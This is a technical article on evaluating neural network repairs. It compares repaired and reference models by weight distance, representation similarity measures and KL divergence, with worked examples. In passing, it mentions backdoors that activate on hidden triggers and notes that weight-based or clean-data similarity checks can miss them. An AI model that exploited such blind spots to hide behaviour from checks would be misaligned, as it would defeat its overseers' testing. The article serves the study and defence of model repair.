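# Judging a repaired model by its distance from a reference: weights, representations and outputs

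## The repaired model, the reference and three kinds of distance

Neural network repair means changing a trained neural network to remove a fault. A common way to judge whether the repair worked is to compare the repaired model with a reference model, such as the same network before the fault appeared. Two networks can be similar in their weights (the numbers they store), their representations (the signals that pass through their layers) or their outputs (the answers they give). Similarity in one of these does not guarantee similarity in the others, so describing a repaired model as "close to the original" is incomplete without specifying in which respect.

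### Weights, activations and outputs

A neural network is a chain of fairly simple functions called layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of stored numbers (the weights) and usually applies a simple rule to the result. A popular rule, ReLU, replaces every negative value with zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, which the next layer takes as input. As *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) explains, when the weights are fixed, each layer's activations are determined by those of the layer before, and so ultimately by the network's input.

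The last layer produces the model's output. In a classifier, this is a probability for each class. In a language model, it is a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The model picks one, adds it to the text and runs again. A layer's activations on a fixed set of inputs form its representation. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025) write this as a table with one row per input and one column per neuron. Unlike weights, activations and outputs exist only for particular inputs, so any comparison of them depends on which inputs the tester chose.

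Training sets the weights. It needs a loss function, which gives a single number that grows as the outputs move away from the desired answers. *An introduction to Neural Networks for Physicists* (2025) uses the squared difference between the two. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. Gradient descent calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, moves all the weights a small step that way, and repeats. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point in training.

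Fine-tuning is more training, starting from an existing checkpoint and using new and usually narrower data. Full fine-tuning may change every weight, and GPT-3 has about 175 billion of them. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which trains far fewer numbers. It freezes a weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction BA, so that the layer uses W₀ + BA. B is tall and thin, A is short and wide, and their shared inner dimension r, the rank, is small. If W₀ is 12,288 by 12,288, it holds about 151 million numbers, while B and A at rank four hold 98,304 between them. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. Afterwards the user can add BA into the stored weights, or subtract it again and get W₀ back, including any damage W₀ had before the repair.

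### KL divergence, with two answers

Outputs are probabilities, and the usual measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all possible answers, where p is the probability the reference gives an answer and q is the probability the repaired model gives it. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose the reference answers a question with 0.9 on "yes" and 0.1 on "no", and the repaired model has 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is

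0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226 nats.

Both models favour "yes", so a test that compares only their top answers would find no difference. If the repaired model put 0.4 on "yes" and 0.6 on "no", its answer would change and the divergence would rise to 0.551. If it put only 0.001 on "yes", the divergence would be about 5.9, because KL divergence grows large when a model gives almost no probability to an answer that is likely under the reference. KL divergence has no upper limit, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

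The divergence is also asymmetric. Swapping the two models in the first example gives 0.311 instead of 0.226, so reports should state the direction used. In practice, testers average over many prompts, which can hide a large divergence on a few of them.

### What counts as a repair

A model most literally needs repair when its weights are corrupted. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a 27-billion-parameter model with strong random noise, and the model then solved none of its test problems. The usual remedies are to reload a clean copy, retrain, or apply a procedure that engineers designed for that type of fault.

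Other repairs start from a model that works as its training left it. An editor may want to correct one outdated fact, such as who holds an office. ROME, a well-known editing method, does this with a rank-one change to a weight matrix, and its successor MEMIT makes many such edits together. A repair may instead aim to restore lost abilities. Fine-tuning on one task can make a model worse at others, as can pruning, which deletes weights to make a model smaller.

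Unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training data from a model, perhaps because the data was private. *PRUNE* (2025) treats this as a form of repair. A repair can also aim to remove misbehaviour that the model learned in training, such as a backdoor, which makes the model behave badly only when a hidden trigger appears in the input.

Software engineers tend to use the word "repair" more narrowly. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) defines fixing as trying to correct a given list of wrong predictions, and leaves out backdoors and unfairness. Of the 36 methods it collects, some retrain the whole model and others adjust the weights of a few suspect neurons. One reason for making smaller changes is to avoid side effects. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) describes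 NeuRecover, a method that changes only a few weights so as not to disturb cases the model already handles.

### Choosing the reference

The choice of reference settles what "close" can mean, and it deserves more thought than it tends to get.

The cleanest reference is the checkpoint before damage. It has the same architecture as the repaired model and its neurons are in the same order, so any remaining difference in the weights comes from either the damage or the repair. The repaired model can therefore be close to this reference in weights, representations and outputs. Anyone who has the checkpoint could reload it instead of repairing the model, so it is mainly useful in experiments. In *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space*, for example, Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues (2026) damaged models on purpose, withheld the original weights from the repairer and used them for scoring.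 Such experiments matter mostly for what they teach about repairs where no clean copy exists.

The base model before fine-tuning is often easy to obtain, but it is only partly the right target. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on contracts and finds that its arithmetic has got worse. The company wants the base model's arithmetic and the fine-tuned model's knowledge of contracts. A repaired model at zero distance from the base model would have lost everything it learned from fine-tuning. The repaired model should be close to the base model on arithmetic but differ from it on contracts, and no single distance between the two sets of weights can express that.

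For unlearning, the natural reference is a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data, so "close" means "behaves as if it had never seen them". Producing this reference takes a lot of compute, and avoiding a full retraining is often the reason for unlearning. The reference is also not unique, because retraining with different random seeds gives different weights, none more correct than the others. A fair test checks whether the unlearned model falls within the ordinary variation among such retrained models, which can't be determined from its weight distance to one of them.

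Often there is no reference model, only a written specification, either a list of correct answers or a rule that the model must obey. A specification has no weights or activations to measure a distance from, so only the repaired model's outputs can be checked. The specification in *PRUNE* requires the repaired model to give the right label on each input in the faulty set and to keep performing well on the remaining data.

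The second part of that specification requires a reference model again, because "keep" has to mean keep relative to something. You et al. use the model as it stood before the fix. They measure backward compatibility by taking the inputs the old model got right and computing the share that the new model gets wrong. The damaged model can therefore be the proper reference for everything except the fault, so one repair may need two references.

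### Three distances and the chain between them

Weight distance measures how far apart two models' parameters are. Representation similarity measures how alike their activations are at a given layer on the same inputs, ignoring differences the tester considers irrelevant, such as a rotation. Functional distance measures how much their outputs differ on a stated set of inputs.

The three distances follow the order of computation. Weights and an input determine the activations, and the activations determine the output. If two models have the same architecture and identical weights, their activations and outputs are identical on every input, including untested ones. This is the only really strong guarantee available, but it applies to the network as a mathematical function, and outputs can differ between runs in practice. Fan and colleagues report that two runs with the same weights and random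 seeds gave answers that began alike and then diverged. It is therefore worth comparing two runs of the reference before reading much into a small difference in generated text.

The guarantee is much weaker when the weights are only nearly identical. A network with a single neuron between input and output shows why. It multiplies a positive input x by a first weight, applies ReLU (which changes nothing here), and multiplies by a second weight. If the weights are 0.01 and 100, the output is x. Adding 0.01 to the first weight doubles the output, while adding 0.01 to the second raises it by only 0.01%, even though both changes have the same weight distance.

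Now take weights of 1 and 1. The output is again x, on every input, although the weights have moved about 99 units from the original pair and the activation in the middle is a hundred times larger. Real ReLU networks have this freedom throughout. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) points to two sources of it, rescaling of this kind and reordering of the neurons, and concludes that direct comparison of parameters is not a reliable measure of functional similarity. Large weight distance between separately trained models is therefore weak evidence of anything. Between a model and its own damaged copy it means rather more, but still not a fixed amount of lost ability: when Fan and colleagues tried noise at 20, 60 and 200 times the normal spread of the matrix's entries, only the last broke the model. (They tried this on 24 easy problems, which would not have caught mild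 harm.)

The distance between two models' activations is also only loosely related to the distance between their outputs. Flipping the sign of the last weight in the small network reverses every output but leaves the middle activation unchanged. Klabunde and colleagues note that a clear difference in outputs implies a difference in representations at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for it, but that models with similar outputs may have quite dissimilar representations.

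Reasoning backwards along the chain, from outputs to representations and weights, is also difficult because a tester sees outputs on only some inputs. Two models may agree because the questions were easy. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) gives a worse case, a model with a learned backdoor that existing similarity measures miss when they use only clean data or the weights.

All this is reason not to assume that a small edit is safe. Keeping edits small, as NeuRecover does, may well reduce side effects on average, but someone still has to test for them.

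### Four claims about a repair

People who say that a repair succeeded may be claiming any of the following:

1. The weights are back to what they were.
2. The behaviour that went wrong is right again.
3. Nothing else changed.
4. The fault will not return.

If a repair restored the weights exactly, the model would behave as it did at the checkpoint before damage, and the repair would have no side effects relative to that checkpoint. Otherwise, claims about weights, behaviour and side effects each need their own evidence. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, a damaged model regained some of its behaviour without regaining its original weights. The undamaged model acted as the repairer and wrote its own numbers into the corrupted rows without reading the original values. On a test of locating items on a screen, accuracy rose from 0% to 89%, compared with 93% for the undamaged model. On held-out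 mathematics problems it reached only 33%, so the extent of the recovery depended on the task.

One of Bolla et al.'s comparisons shows the difference between the first three claims. They damaged Qwen2.5, a small language model, until it got none of a set of adjective-completion questions right; the original scored 76.6%. Training a LoRA on the damaged model raised the score to 89.6%, which is an excellent repair if judged only by correct answers. But the weights ended up about 18% further from the original than the damaged model's were, and on 50 unrelated factual prompts the outputs had a KL divergence of 2.43 nats from the original's. A direct edit that removed the suspect component of the weights scored 76.6%, with a divergence of 0.006 nats. Fifty prompts is a small preservation set (the inputs used to check that nothing else changed), but the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain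 so large a gap. The conflict between fixing a fault and preserving other behaviour also seems to arise with other kinds of damage. You et al. tested 16 fixing methods and found none that fixed best while also improving accuracy and preserving robustness, fairness and backward compatibility.

The claim that the fault will not return is the hardest to support, because it concerns what happens after the test. The LoRA repair is the simplest example. The adapter compensates for damage that remains in the frozen matrix, so subtracting the adapter restores the damaged model exactly. When training introduced the fault, whatever remains of it is harder to locate, and the repairer has to look for it indirectly. One way is a relearning test, in which the repairer trains the repaired model briefly and measures how fast the old behaviour returns. A model can match its reference on every prompt in the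 preservation set and still fail this test.

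## Measuring the distance between weights

Comparing weights is the simplest way to compare a repaired model with its reference, because it needs no test inputs. If the two models share an architecture, the tester subtracts one model's weights from the other's. A difference of zero guarantees identical outputs, but any other value is much harder to interpret.

### Three measures and what each divides by

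Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences between corresponding weights. For matrices, this is the Frobenius norm of the difference. It isn't normalized, so it depends on the number of weights and their typical size. A distance of 1 could mean that one weight moved by 1, or that a million weights each moved by 0.001.

Cosine similarity measures the angle between the two lists of weights. The tester multiplies corresponding weights, adds the products, and divides by the product of the two lists' Euclidean lengths. A score of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction. Dividing by the lengths discards overall scale, which can matter a lot. Doubling every weight in a two-layer ReLU network without constant terms quadruples its output, but the cosine similarity between the original and doubled weights is still 1.

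Relative weight error divides by the size of the damage. Bolla and colleagues compute it as

E = √( Σ‖W_repaired − W_reference‖² / Σ‖W_damaged − W_reference‖² ),

where the sums run over the layers. The damaged model scores 1 and an exact restoration scores 0. There is no upper limit, because a repair can move the weights further away than the damage did.

A repair can remove a fault without restoring the original weights. For example, a column of the original matrix is (1, 2), and the damage adds (3, 0), making it (4, 2). The repairer identifies the horizontal direction as faulty and deletes everything in it, which removes the original 1 along with the added 3 and leaves (0, 2). The repaired column is 1 unit from the original and the damaged one was 3 units away, so the relative weight error is 0.33. The cosine similarity to the original rises from 0.80 to 0.89.

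Because this error is divided by the size of the damage, it can't rank repairs of faults of different sizes. If the damage had added (30, 0), the same repair would have left the same column (0, 2) but scored 0.033. Bolla et al. also warn that a fall from 1 to 0.07, a 93% reduction in a ratio of norms, doesn't mean that 93% of the model's abilities have returned. Some repairs adjust the activations while the model runs and leave the stored matrices unchanged, so their error stays at exactly 1 even if the outputs improve.

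Some reports instead give the share of the distance that the repair removed, which is one minus the relative weight error. *Weight Space Programming for Vision Language Model Repair* (2026) does this. In that paper, the repairs that retrained the damaged matrix recovered the most accuracy but removed none of the distance.

### Different weights, identical outputs

Weight distance is an unreliable measure of functional difference partly because of symmetry, which means that many different sets of weights compute the same function. The earlier one-neuron network, with weights w and v, computes v·relu(wx). With (w, v) = (1, 2), it returns 2x for positive x and zero otherwise. With (10, 0.2), it returns the same outputs, because relu(10x) is ten times relu(x) and the smaller v cancels the factor of ten. The distance between the two pairs is √(9² + 1.8²) = 9.18. The pair (1, 1.5) is only 0.5 from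 (1, 2), but it reduces every nonzero output by 25%.

Cosine similarity does no better. It is 0.47 for the pair that computes the same function and 0.99 for the pair that doesn't. Relative weight error can be worse. Suppose the reference is (1, 2), the damaged model is (1, 1.5), and the repaired model is (10, 0.2). The repaired model gives the same output as the reference on every input, but its relative weight error is 18.4.

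*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes this rescaling and two other changes that preserve outputs. One is reordering the neurons in a layer, which works with any activation function as long as each neuron's outgoing weights move with it. Take a network with two hidden neurons, one with (w, v) = (1, 3) and the other with (−1, 1). Swapping them leaves the function unchanged, but each of the four weights changes by 2, so the distance is 4. A layer of 512 neurons has 512! orderings, a number with 1,167 digits. A damaged model keeps the neuron order of its earlier checkpoint, so reordering matters mainly when the reference was trained separately.

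The remaining change depends on the data. If the same corner pixel is black, with value zero, in every image in a dataset, the weights that read it can take any values without affecting the output on those images. Changing these weights can affect the output on an image with a bright corner, so it preserves the function only on inputs like those already seen.

Whether there are further symmetries depends on the network. According to the literature review in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026), classical results for smooth activation functions such as tanh show that the function a network computes determines its weights up to reordering and sign flips. For ReLU networks, researchers have proved the corresponding result (up to reordering and positive rescaling) only under certain conditions or for certain sets of weights. It can't hold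 for all weights, because if the last layer's weights are all zero, the earlier layers' weights don't affect the output.

LoRA adapters have their own symmetry, because doubling the matrix B and halving A leaves the correction BA unchanged. Anyone comparing two adapters should therefore compare the products BA rather than the individual matrices.

### Sensitive and insensitive directions

The other reason is that outputs depend much more on some weights than on others. The Fisher information matrix F describes this dependence and can be used to estimate the KL divergence that a small weight change produces.

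To derive the estimate, take one input and let p(y) be the probability that the reference gives to answer y. Now change the weights by a small list of amounts, Δ. The logarithm of p(y) changes by approximately

g·Δ + ½ΔᵀHΔ,

where g lists the slopes of ln p(y) with respect to each weight and H is the table of its second derivatives. The KL divergence is minus the average of this change, with each answer weighted by its probability under the reference. Since the probabilities always add up to 1, their slopes add up to zero, and the average of g is therefore zero. For the same reason, the average of H equals minus the average of ggᵀ. This leaves

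KL ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ,

where F is the average of ggᵀ over answers and inputs. Each number on the diagonal of F is the average squared slope for one weight.

Suppose a model has two weights and F = diag(100, 0.0001). A step of 0.1 along the first axis has an estimated effect of ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 nats. A step of 10 along the second has an estimated effect of ½ × 0.0001 × 10² = 0.005 nats. The second step is a hundred times longer, but its estimated effect is a hundredth as large.

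The approximation holds only for small changes, and a step of 10 may well be too large. Take a model with one weight θ that answers "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = −10 it almost never answers "yes", and F is about 0.000045. For a step of +10, the formula predicts a divergence of 0.0023 nats. The step takes the model to a fifty-fifty answer, and the true divergence is 0.69 nats, about 300 times the prediction. The formula is so far off because it uses the slope at the start of the step, which is tiny, and the slope grows along the way.

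Fisher weighting also handles rescaling only locally. If the output of v·relu(wx) is the mean of a normal distribution with unit variance, the KL divergence is half the squared difference between outputs. At the earlier point (1, 2) with x = 1, F then has rows (4, 2) and (2, 1). The resulting estimate of the divergence is correct for the move to (1, 1.5), at 0.125 nats, but it is 131 nats for the move to (10, 0.2), which leaves the output unchanged.

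The full matrix is far too big for a modern network. A model with half a billion weights would need 2.5 × 10¹⁷ entries. *Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance* (Dhawan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reviews the usual approximations. The least computationally demanding one keeps only the diagonal, as if the weights acted independently. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method for learning a new task without forgetting an old one, uses this diagonal to penalise changes to weights that mattered for the old task. A Kronecker-factored approximation keeps more of the interactions between weights.

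Dropping the interactions makes the estimate less accurate even for small steps. Moving from (1, 2) to (1.01, 1.98) is almost exactly a rescaling, and the full matrix gives an estimated effect of zero. The diagonal alone gives 0.0004 nats, because it adds the effects of the two changes without the interaction term that cancels them.

Dhawan et al. also caution against the "empirical Fisher", which many researchers compute from the gradients they already have from training. The derivation above requires answers drawn from the model's own probabilities, and the empirical version can behave differently. More seriously, they found that even the exact quadratic formula sometimes did poorly at preventing forgetting when networks learned several tasks in turn. They attribute this to the quadratic approximation itself, and propose a method that approximates each activation function separately and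 so retains the interactions between weights in different layers.

A tester who has both models and some suitable inputs can run them and compute the KL divergence. Fisher weighting is more useful when the original data is no longer available, or as a penalty during the repair.

### From close outputs back to close weights

Because a network's outputs vary continuously with its weights, a small enough change in the weights is guaranteed to change the outputs only slightly on any bounded set of inputs. How small the change must be depends on the network. In the earlier example with weights of 0.01 and 100, adding 0.01 to the first weight doubled the output. Continuity therefore does not give a fixed weight distance below which a repair is safe.

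Networks with close outputs need not have close weights, because rescaling can change the weights greatly without changing the outputs. Mathematicians have studied a weaker guarantee, that at least one set of weights for the second function lies near the weights of the first, allowing for any reordering or rescaling. If this holds, with a bound on the weight distance in terms of the output distance, the mapping from weights to functions is "inverse stable".

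In *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (2018), Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender proved that inverse stability fails for every activation function in practical use. They showed that the outputs of a sequence of networks can shrink towards zero everywhere while every possible choice of weights that produces those outputs grows without limit.

Berner, Elbrächter and Grohs (2019), in *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks*, give a concrete case with two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

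k·relu(k·x₁) − k·relu(k·x₁ − x₂/k²).

The two terms nearly cancel, and the output never exceeds 1/k in size. With k = 100, the output is always within 0.01 of that of a network whose weights are all zero. But in a thin sliver of the input space, one neuron is on and the other is off, and the output there has a slope of k², or 10,000. Any network with two hidden neurons needs at least one weight above 70 to produce a slope that steep.

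Berner and colleagues show that even if a network almost matches a target function in both outputs and slopes, matching it exactly can require a large change in the weights. Suppose a network has two neurons that both take x₁ as input, and each contributes relu(x₁) to the output. The target function is 2·relu(x₁) plus a tiny multiple of relu(x₂). The network's outputs and slopes are almost right, but to match the target exactly, one neuron must switch from x₁ to x₂. This changes some weight by at least 1, however tiny the extra term is. Similar problems arise when a neuron has a large incoming weight and an outgoing weight of zero, or when neurons point in opposite directions and cancel.

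Excluding these cases gives a positive result for networks with one hidden layer. Each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights must have the same maximum size, no two neurons may point in the same direction, and two chosen incoming weights of every neuron must be positive, which rules out opposite directions. If the slopes of two such networks differ by at most s, the second function can be produced by weights that are each within 4√s of the corresponding weight in the first network. The square root makes this bound rather weak. A slope difference of 0.01 guarantees only that some suitable weights lie within 0.4, and guaranteeing 0.04 requires a slope difference of 0.0001.

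The theorem also shows only that nearby weights exist, and the repaired model may have different ones. It applies only if the slopes match everywhere, which nobody can check with a finite set of test questions. It doesn't cover deep networks, a case Berner et al. left open, partly because each ReLU neuron can discard half of what it receives from the previous layer.

Matching outputs are not evidence that a repair has restored the reference weights, even if the repair trains the model to imitate the reference. Petersen and colleagues point out that the remaining error can become very small while the weights are still far from their target, and that gradient descent then takes such small steps that the weights may hardly get any closer.

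### Aligning two networks before comparing them

One remedy for symmetry is to put both networks in a standard form before comparing their weights. According to *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, networks that differ only by reordering or rescaling should end up with the same form, each function should have one form (or very few), and a definite algorithm should produce it.

Removing the scale is the easier part. Dividing each neuron's incoming weights by their overall length and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same amount turns (10, 0.2) into (1, 2) and leaves (1, 1.5) unchanged. Their distances from (1, 2) are now 0 and 0.5, which is the right order.

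The correction for scale has to be made neuron by neuron. Researchers met the same problem when studying "flatness", meaning how slowly the loss rises as the weights move away from a trained solution. Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021) recount in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization* that rescaling can change many flatness measures arbitrarily without changing any output. Later measures corrected for the scale of whole layers, but rescaling individual neurons could still change them.

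Ordering the neurons is harder. A tiny change in the weights can reorder a list sorted by some property of those weights, though sorting is quick. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* instead runs both networks on a sample of inputs and records which inputs switch each neuron on. It scores each pair of neurons by how much their lists of inputs overlap, then uses the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, to find the one-to-one matching with the lowest total mismatch. Positive rescaling doesn't affect these lists, because it never changes whether a neuron is on. However, the matching depends on the sample, so the comparison now requires test inputs.

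The tester can also mix the two models' weights in varying proportions, from all of one to all of the other, and measure the loss of each mixture. The interpolation barrier is the largest amount by which this loss rises above a straight line between the two models' own losses. A low barrier means that the two models lie in the same low-loss region, at least along the straight path between their weights.

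Without alignment, the barrier can be badly misleading. Halfway between (1, 2) and (10, 0.2) is (5.5, 1.1), which returns 6.05x instead of 2x. At x = 1, with squared error as the loss, the barrier between these two identical functions is 16.4. The swapped pair of neurons above has a barrier of 9 at x = 1, because averaging 1 with −1 sets both incoming weights to zero and the halfway network outputs 0 instead of 3. But the barrier between (1, 2) and the damaged (1, 1.5) is zero, because the loss climbs towards the damaged model without rising above the straight line between the two models' losses. A repair can therefore fail even when the barrier is low, so the tester also needs to report the losses at both ends.

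Alignment and canonical forms remove the symmetries that their designers know about. They don't correct for the model's outputs being more sensitive to some weight changes than to others, so even a distance between well-aligned weights needs Fisher weighting or, better, a direct comparison of outputs.

### Weight change in trained networks

All of these examples are small or deliberately awkward. Weight distance may behave better in networks produced by ordinary training, but an early test gave this idea only partial support. In *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018) trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They compared how far the weights and the outputs moved between single updates, between successive passes through the data (epochs), and from the starting point.

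Measured from the starting point, weight distance and functional distance rose together. For most of training, however, the outputs tended to change less in epochs when the weights changed more. A given weight change also had a larger effect on the outputs early in training than later, and the ratio of output change to weight change stabilised only around when test error stopped improving. The broad pattern held without batch normalisation and weight decay, two common training techniques that affect the scale of the weights. This suggests that even within one training run of one network, a given weight distance does not correspond to a fixed functional distance.

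They also trained the network from three random starting points on 5,000 of the images. The weights started far apart and moved further apart. The outputs began almost the same, followed nearly the same path for a while and then separated. All three networks learned the training images perfectly and scored about 50% on new ones.

These networks were small by current standards, and a repair usually starts from a fully trained model, where the ratio was at least steadier. But Benjamin and colleagues also found that a few hundred examples were enough to estimate the distance between outputs to within a few percent, which weakens the case for using the distance between weights as a substitute to save computation.

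Some researchers have tried to judge a network's quality from its weights alone, without a reference or data. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, start with the rescaling argument. Multiplying one layer by b and dividing the next by b preserves the function exactly, but the choice of b can make any of several metrics based on the size of a layer's weights arbitrarily large or small. Size is therefore weak evidence on its own, including when weight norms grow after many edits or when someone uses weight change to predict forgetting.

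This argument does not rule out alpha, a popular metric that describes how quickly the large values in a layer's spectrum (the eigenvalues of WᵀW) thin out. Its proponents regard values between 2 and 6 as a sign of good training. To test it, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 100 networks to recognise handwritten digits, reaching an average accuracy of 96.8%. They then replaced one layer at a time, either with the values it had before training or with new random values from the same distribution.

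Resetting any one of the three middle layers to its values from before training lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. Replacing any layer's values with new random ones lowered it by about 87 points, to chance level. Alpha varied over a similarly wide range in both cases, and its correlation with the difference in performance was close to zero. When single layers of larger models, including two versions of GPT-2, were given random values, alpha was again almost no help in predicting how much performance fell.

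This is fairly strong evidence against using alpha to test whether a layer works. It is weaker evidence that different weights can compute the same function, because resetting a layer preserves the function only approximately. With the third layer reset, the network gave the same answer as before on 96.2% of the test images and lost 1.9 points of accuracy, but its average KL divergence from the original was 0.289 nats. That is more than the 0.226 nats in the earlier example, where a model's confidence in "yes" fell from 0.9 to 0.6.

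## Measuring the similarity of internal representations

Comparing two models' activations layer by layer can show where they begin to process an input differently, which is not visible from their answers alone. The similarity score depends on several choices the tester makes before calculating it.

### Collecting the activations

The tester first runs the same inputs through both models. For a repair, these should include inputs that triggered the fault and a preservation set, with a separate score for each. Language models must also process the same fixed text, because if each generates its own continuation of a prompt, the later activations come from different inputs.

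Badly chosen inputs can hide a difference between models. For *ReSi*, a benchmark for similarity measures, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) trained some classifiers on data with an artificial clue that gave away the right answer, and others on data where the clue was random. They then collected activations on test inputs with random clues. If the clue had also given away the right answer in the test inputs, the two kinds of classifier might have been much harder to tell apart.

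The tester must also choose which layers to compare. *ReSi* mostly uses the last hidden layer, which is closest to the output, but locating a change requires comparing several layers. A language model also has separate activations for every token, so the tester must pick a position or average over all of them. For classifiers built on language models, Klabunde and colleagues used the token that feeds the final classifier, and also tried the average. Averaging can dilute a local change. If the activations differ at only one token in a hundred, the average moves by a hundredth of that difference.

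This gives two tables with a row for each input, X for the reference and Y for the repaired model. The tester centres them by subtracting each neuron's mean. If a repair raises one neuron's activation by 5 on every input, centring removes the change, even though the next layer still receives it and the model's answers may change. So it is worth comparing the neurons' means separately.

### Which differences to ignore

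Most similarity measures are designed to ignore some differences. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argue that a measure should ignore uniform rescaling and rotation. A rotation mixes the neurons' activations without changing the distance between any two inputs. Rotations and reflections together include every reordering of the neurons, so such a measure also works on separately trained networks.

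Kornblith and colleagues advise against similarity measures that ignore every invertible linear map, since these maps can stretch some directions and shrink others. The directions with the most variance tend to be similar across training runs, so their size carries information. Such a measure also gives the same score to almost any pair of representations when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. With 50 prompts and 1,000 neurons, for example, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older measure of this kind, could not distinguish a good repair from noise.

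Ignoring rotation is harder to justify for repairs, because the repaired model's later layers depend on the order of the neurons, which is normally the same as in the reference. Suppose the output is the first neuron's activation minus the second's. Swapping the two neurons without changing the later layers reverses the sign of every output, but leaves any measure that ignores rotation and reflection unchanged. When both models come from the same checkpoint, the tester can also report the relative difference, ‖X − Y‖/‖X‖, without aligning the representations first.

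A similarity measure that ignores rotation also misses changes in what individual neurons do. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary digit-recognition networks with networks whose neurons respond more sharply to single digits. It reports that both groups had an average linear CKA of 0.976 with the ordinary networks, while a measure of how the neurons are organised fell from 0.958 for the ordinary group to 0.502 for the sharper one. This matters if someone plans to edit or prune single neurons after the repair.

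### Three measures

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is probably the best-known measure. With centred tables and Frobenius norms, it is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖).

The numerator combines the covariances between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other. The denominator scales the result so that identical representations score 1. Kornblith and colleagues show that comparing inputs instead of neurons gives the same score. The table XXᵀ contains the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs, and linear CKA is the cosine similarity between this table and YYᵀ. The score is high when pairs of inputs that are similar in one model are also similar in the other. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling a representation doesn't change the score, and neither does a constant shift, because the activations are centred.

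CKA still needs many inputs. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that CKA can be spuriously high when there are many neurons per input. For two unrelated tables of random normal numbers, each with n inputs and p neurons, the expected CKA is roughly p/(n + p). With 1,000 neurons, this is 0.95 for 50 inputs and 0.09 for 10,000. A tester with few prompts should use an estimator that corrects for this bias.

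Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, compares pairs of inputs directly. For each model, the tester calculates a dissimilarity between every pair of inputs, and then correlates the two lists of dissimilarities:

RSA(X, Y) = corr(D_X, D_Y).

Suppose a neuron in the reference model has activations of 0, 1 and 3 on three inputs. The pairwise distances are 1, 3 and 2. If the activations in the repaired model are 0, 2 and 6, every distance doubles and RSA is 1. If they are 0, 3 and 1, the distances are 3, 1 and 2, and RSA is −1.

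The differences RSA ignores depend on the dissimilarity measure. With Euclidean distance, it ignores rotation, constant shifts and uniform rescaling. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) uses one minus the correlation between two inputs' activations, which also ignores the overall strength of each input's activations. Contrary to the paper's description, this version is not strictly unaffected by rotation, because the correlation subtracts each input's average over the neurons and a rotation can change that average. The paper also cites recent theoretical work showing that RSA and linear CKA are equivalent under suitable centring, so agreement between the two often adds little evidence.

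Orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one table to fit the other as closely as possible, and measures the remaining difference. Its square is

d² = min ‖Y − XR‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖₊,

where R ranges over all rotations and reflections, and ‖·‖₊ here means the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches space along its main directions). If the tester first scales both tables to have a norm of 1, the measure ignores uniform rescaling and d² lies between 0 and 2. Without that step, a change in the overall strength of the activations counts as a difference. Klabunde and colleagues tested both versions and found that this small change in preprocessing had a substantial effect on which properties of the models the distance captured.

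### A high score with a lost function

A representation can keep nearly all its variance and lose the only part that the output needs. Suppose that at some layer the reference has two uncorrelated features, with variances of 100 and 1, and that the output reads only the second. The repair keeps the first feature exactly and erases the second. After division by the number of inputs, which cancels in the formula, XᵀX is diag(100, 1), while YᵀX and YᵀY are both diag(100, 0). Then

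CKA = 100² / (√(100² + 1²) × 100) = 0.99995.

The CKA score of 0.99995 is almost perfect, although the output can no longer depend on the input. RSA with squared Euclidean distances gives the same score if the features are independent and normally distributed. The squared Procrustes distance between the scaled tables is 0.0099, which is about 200 times the difference between the CKA score and 1 but still tiny on a scale from 0 to 2.

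If the repair instead keeps the second feature and erases the first, the output is exactly right and CKA is 0.01. CKA gives both results because it squares the variances, so the first feature outweighs the second by 10,000 to 1. The ratio is only 100 to 1 in Procrustes distance, but neither measure accounts for which feature the output depends on.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found the same weakness in BERT, an early language model. They deleted principal components (directions ranked by variance) from the activations of its last layer, starting with the smallest. To see what information remained, they trained a simple classifier on the activations to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and measured its accuracy, called probing accuracy. They counted a deletion as detectable once the distance between the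 original and remaining activations exceeded the distance between two BERT models trained from different random seeds.

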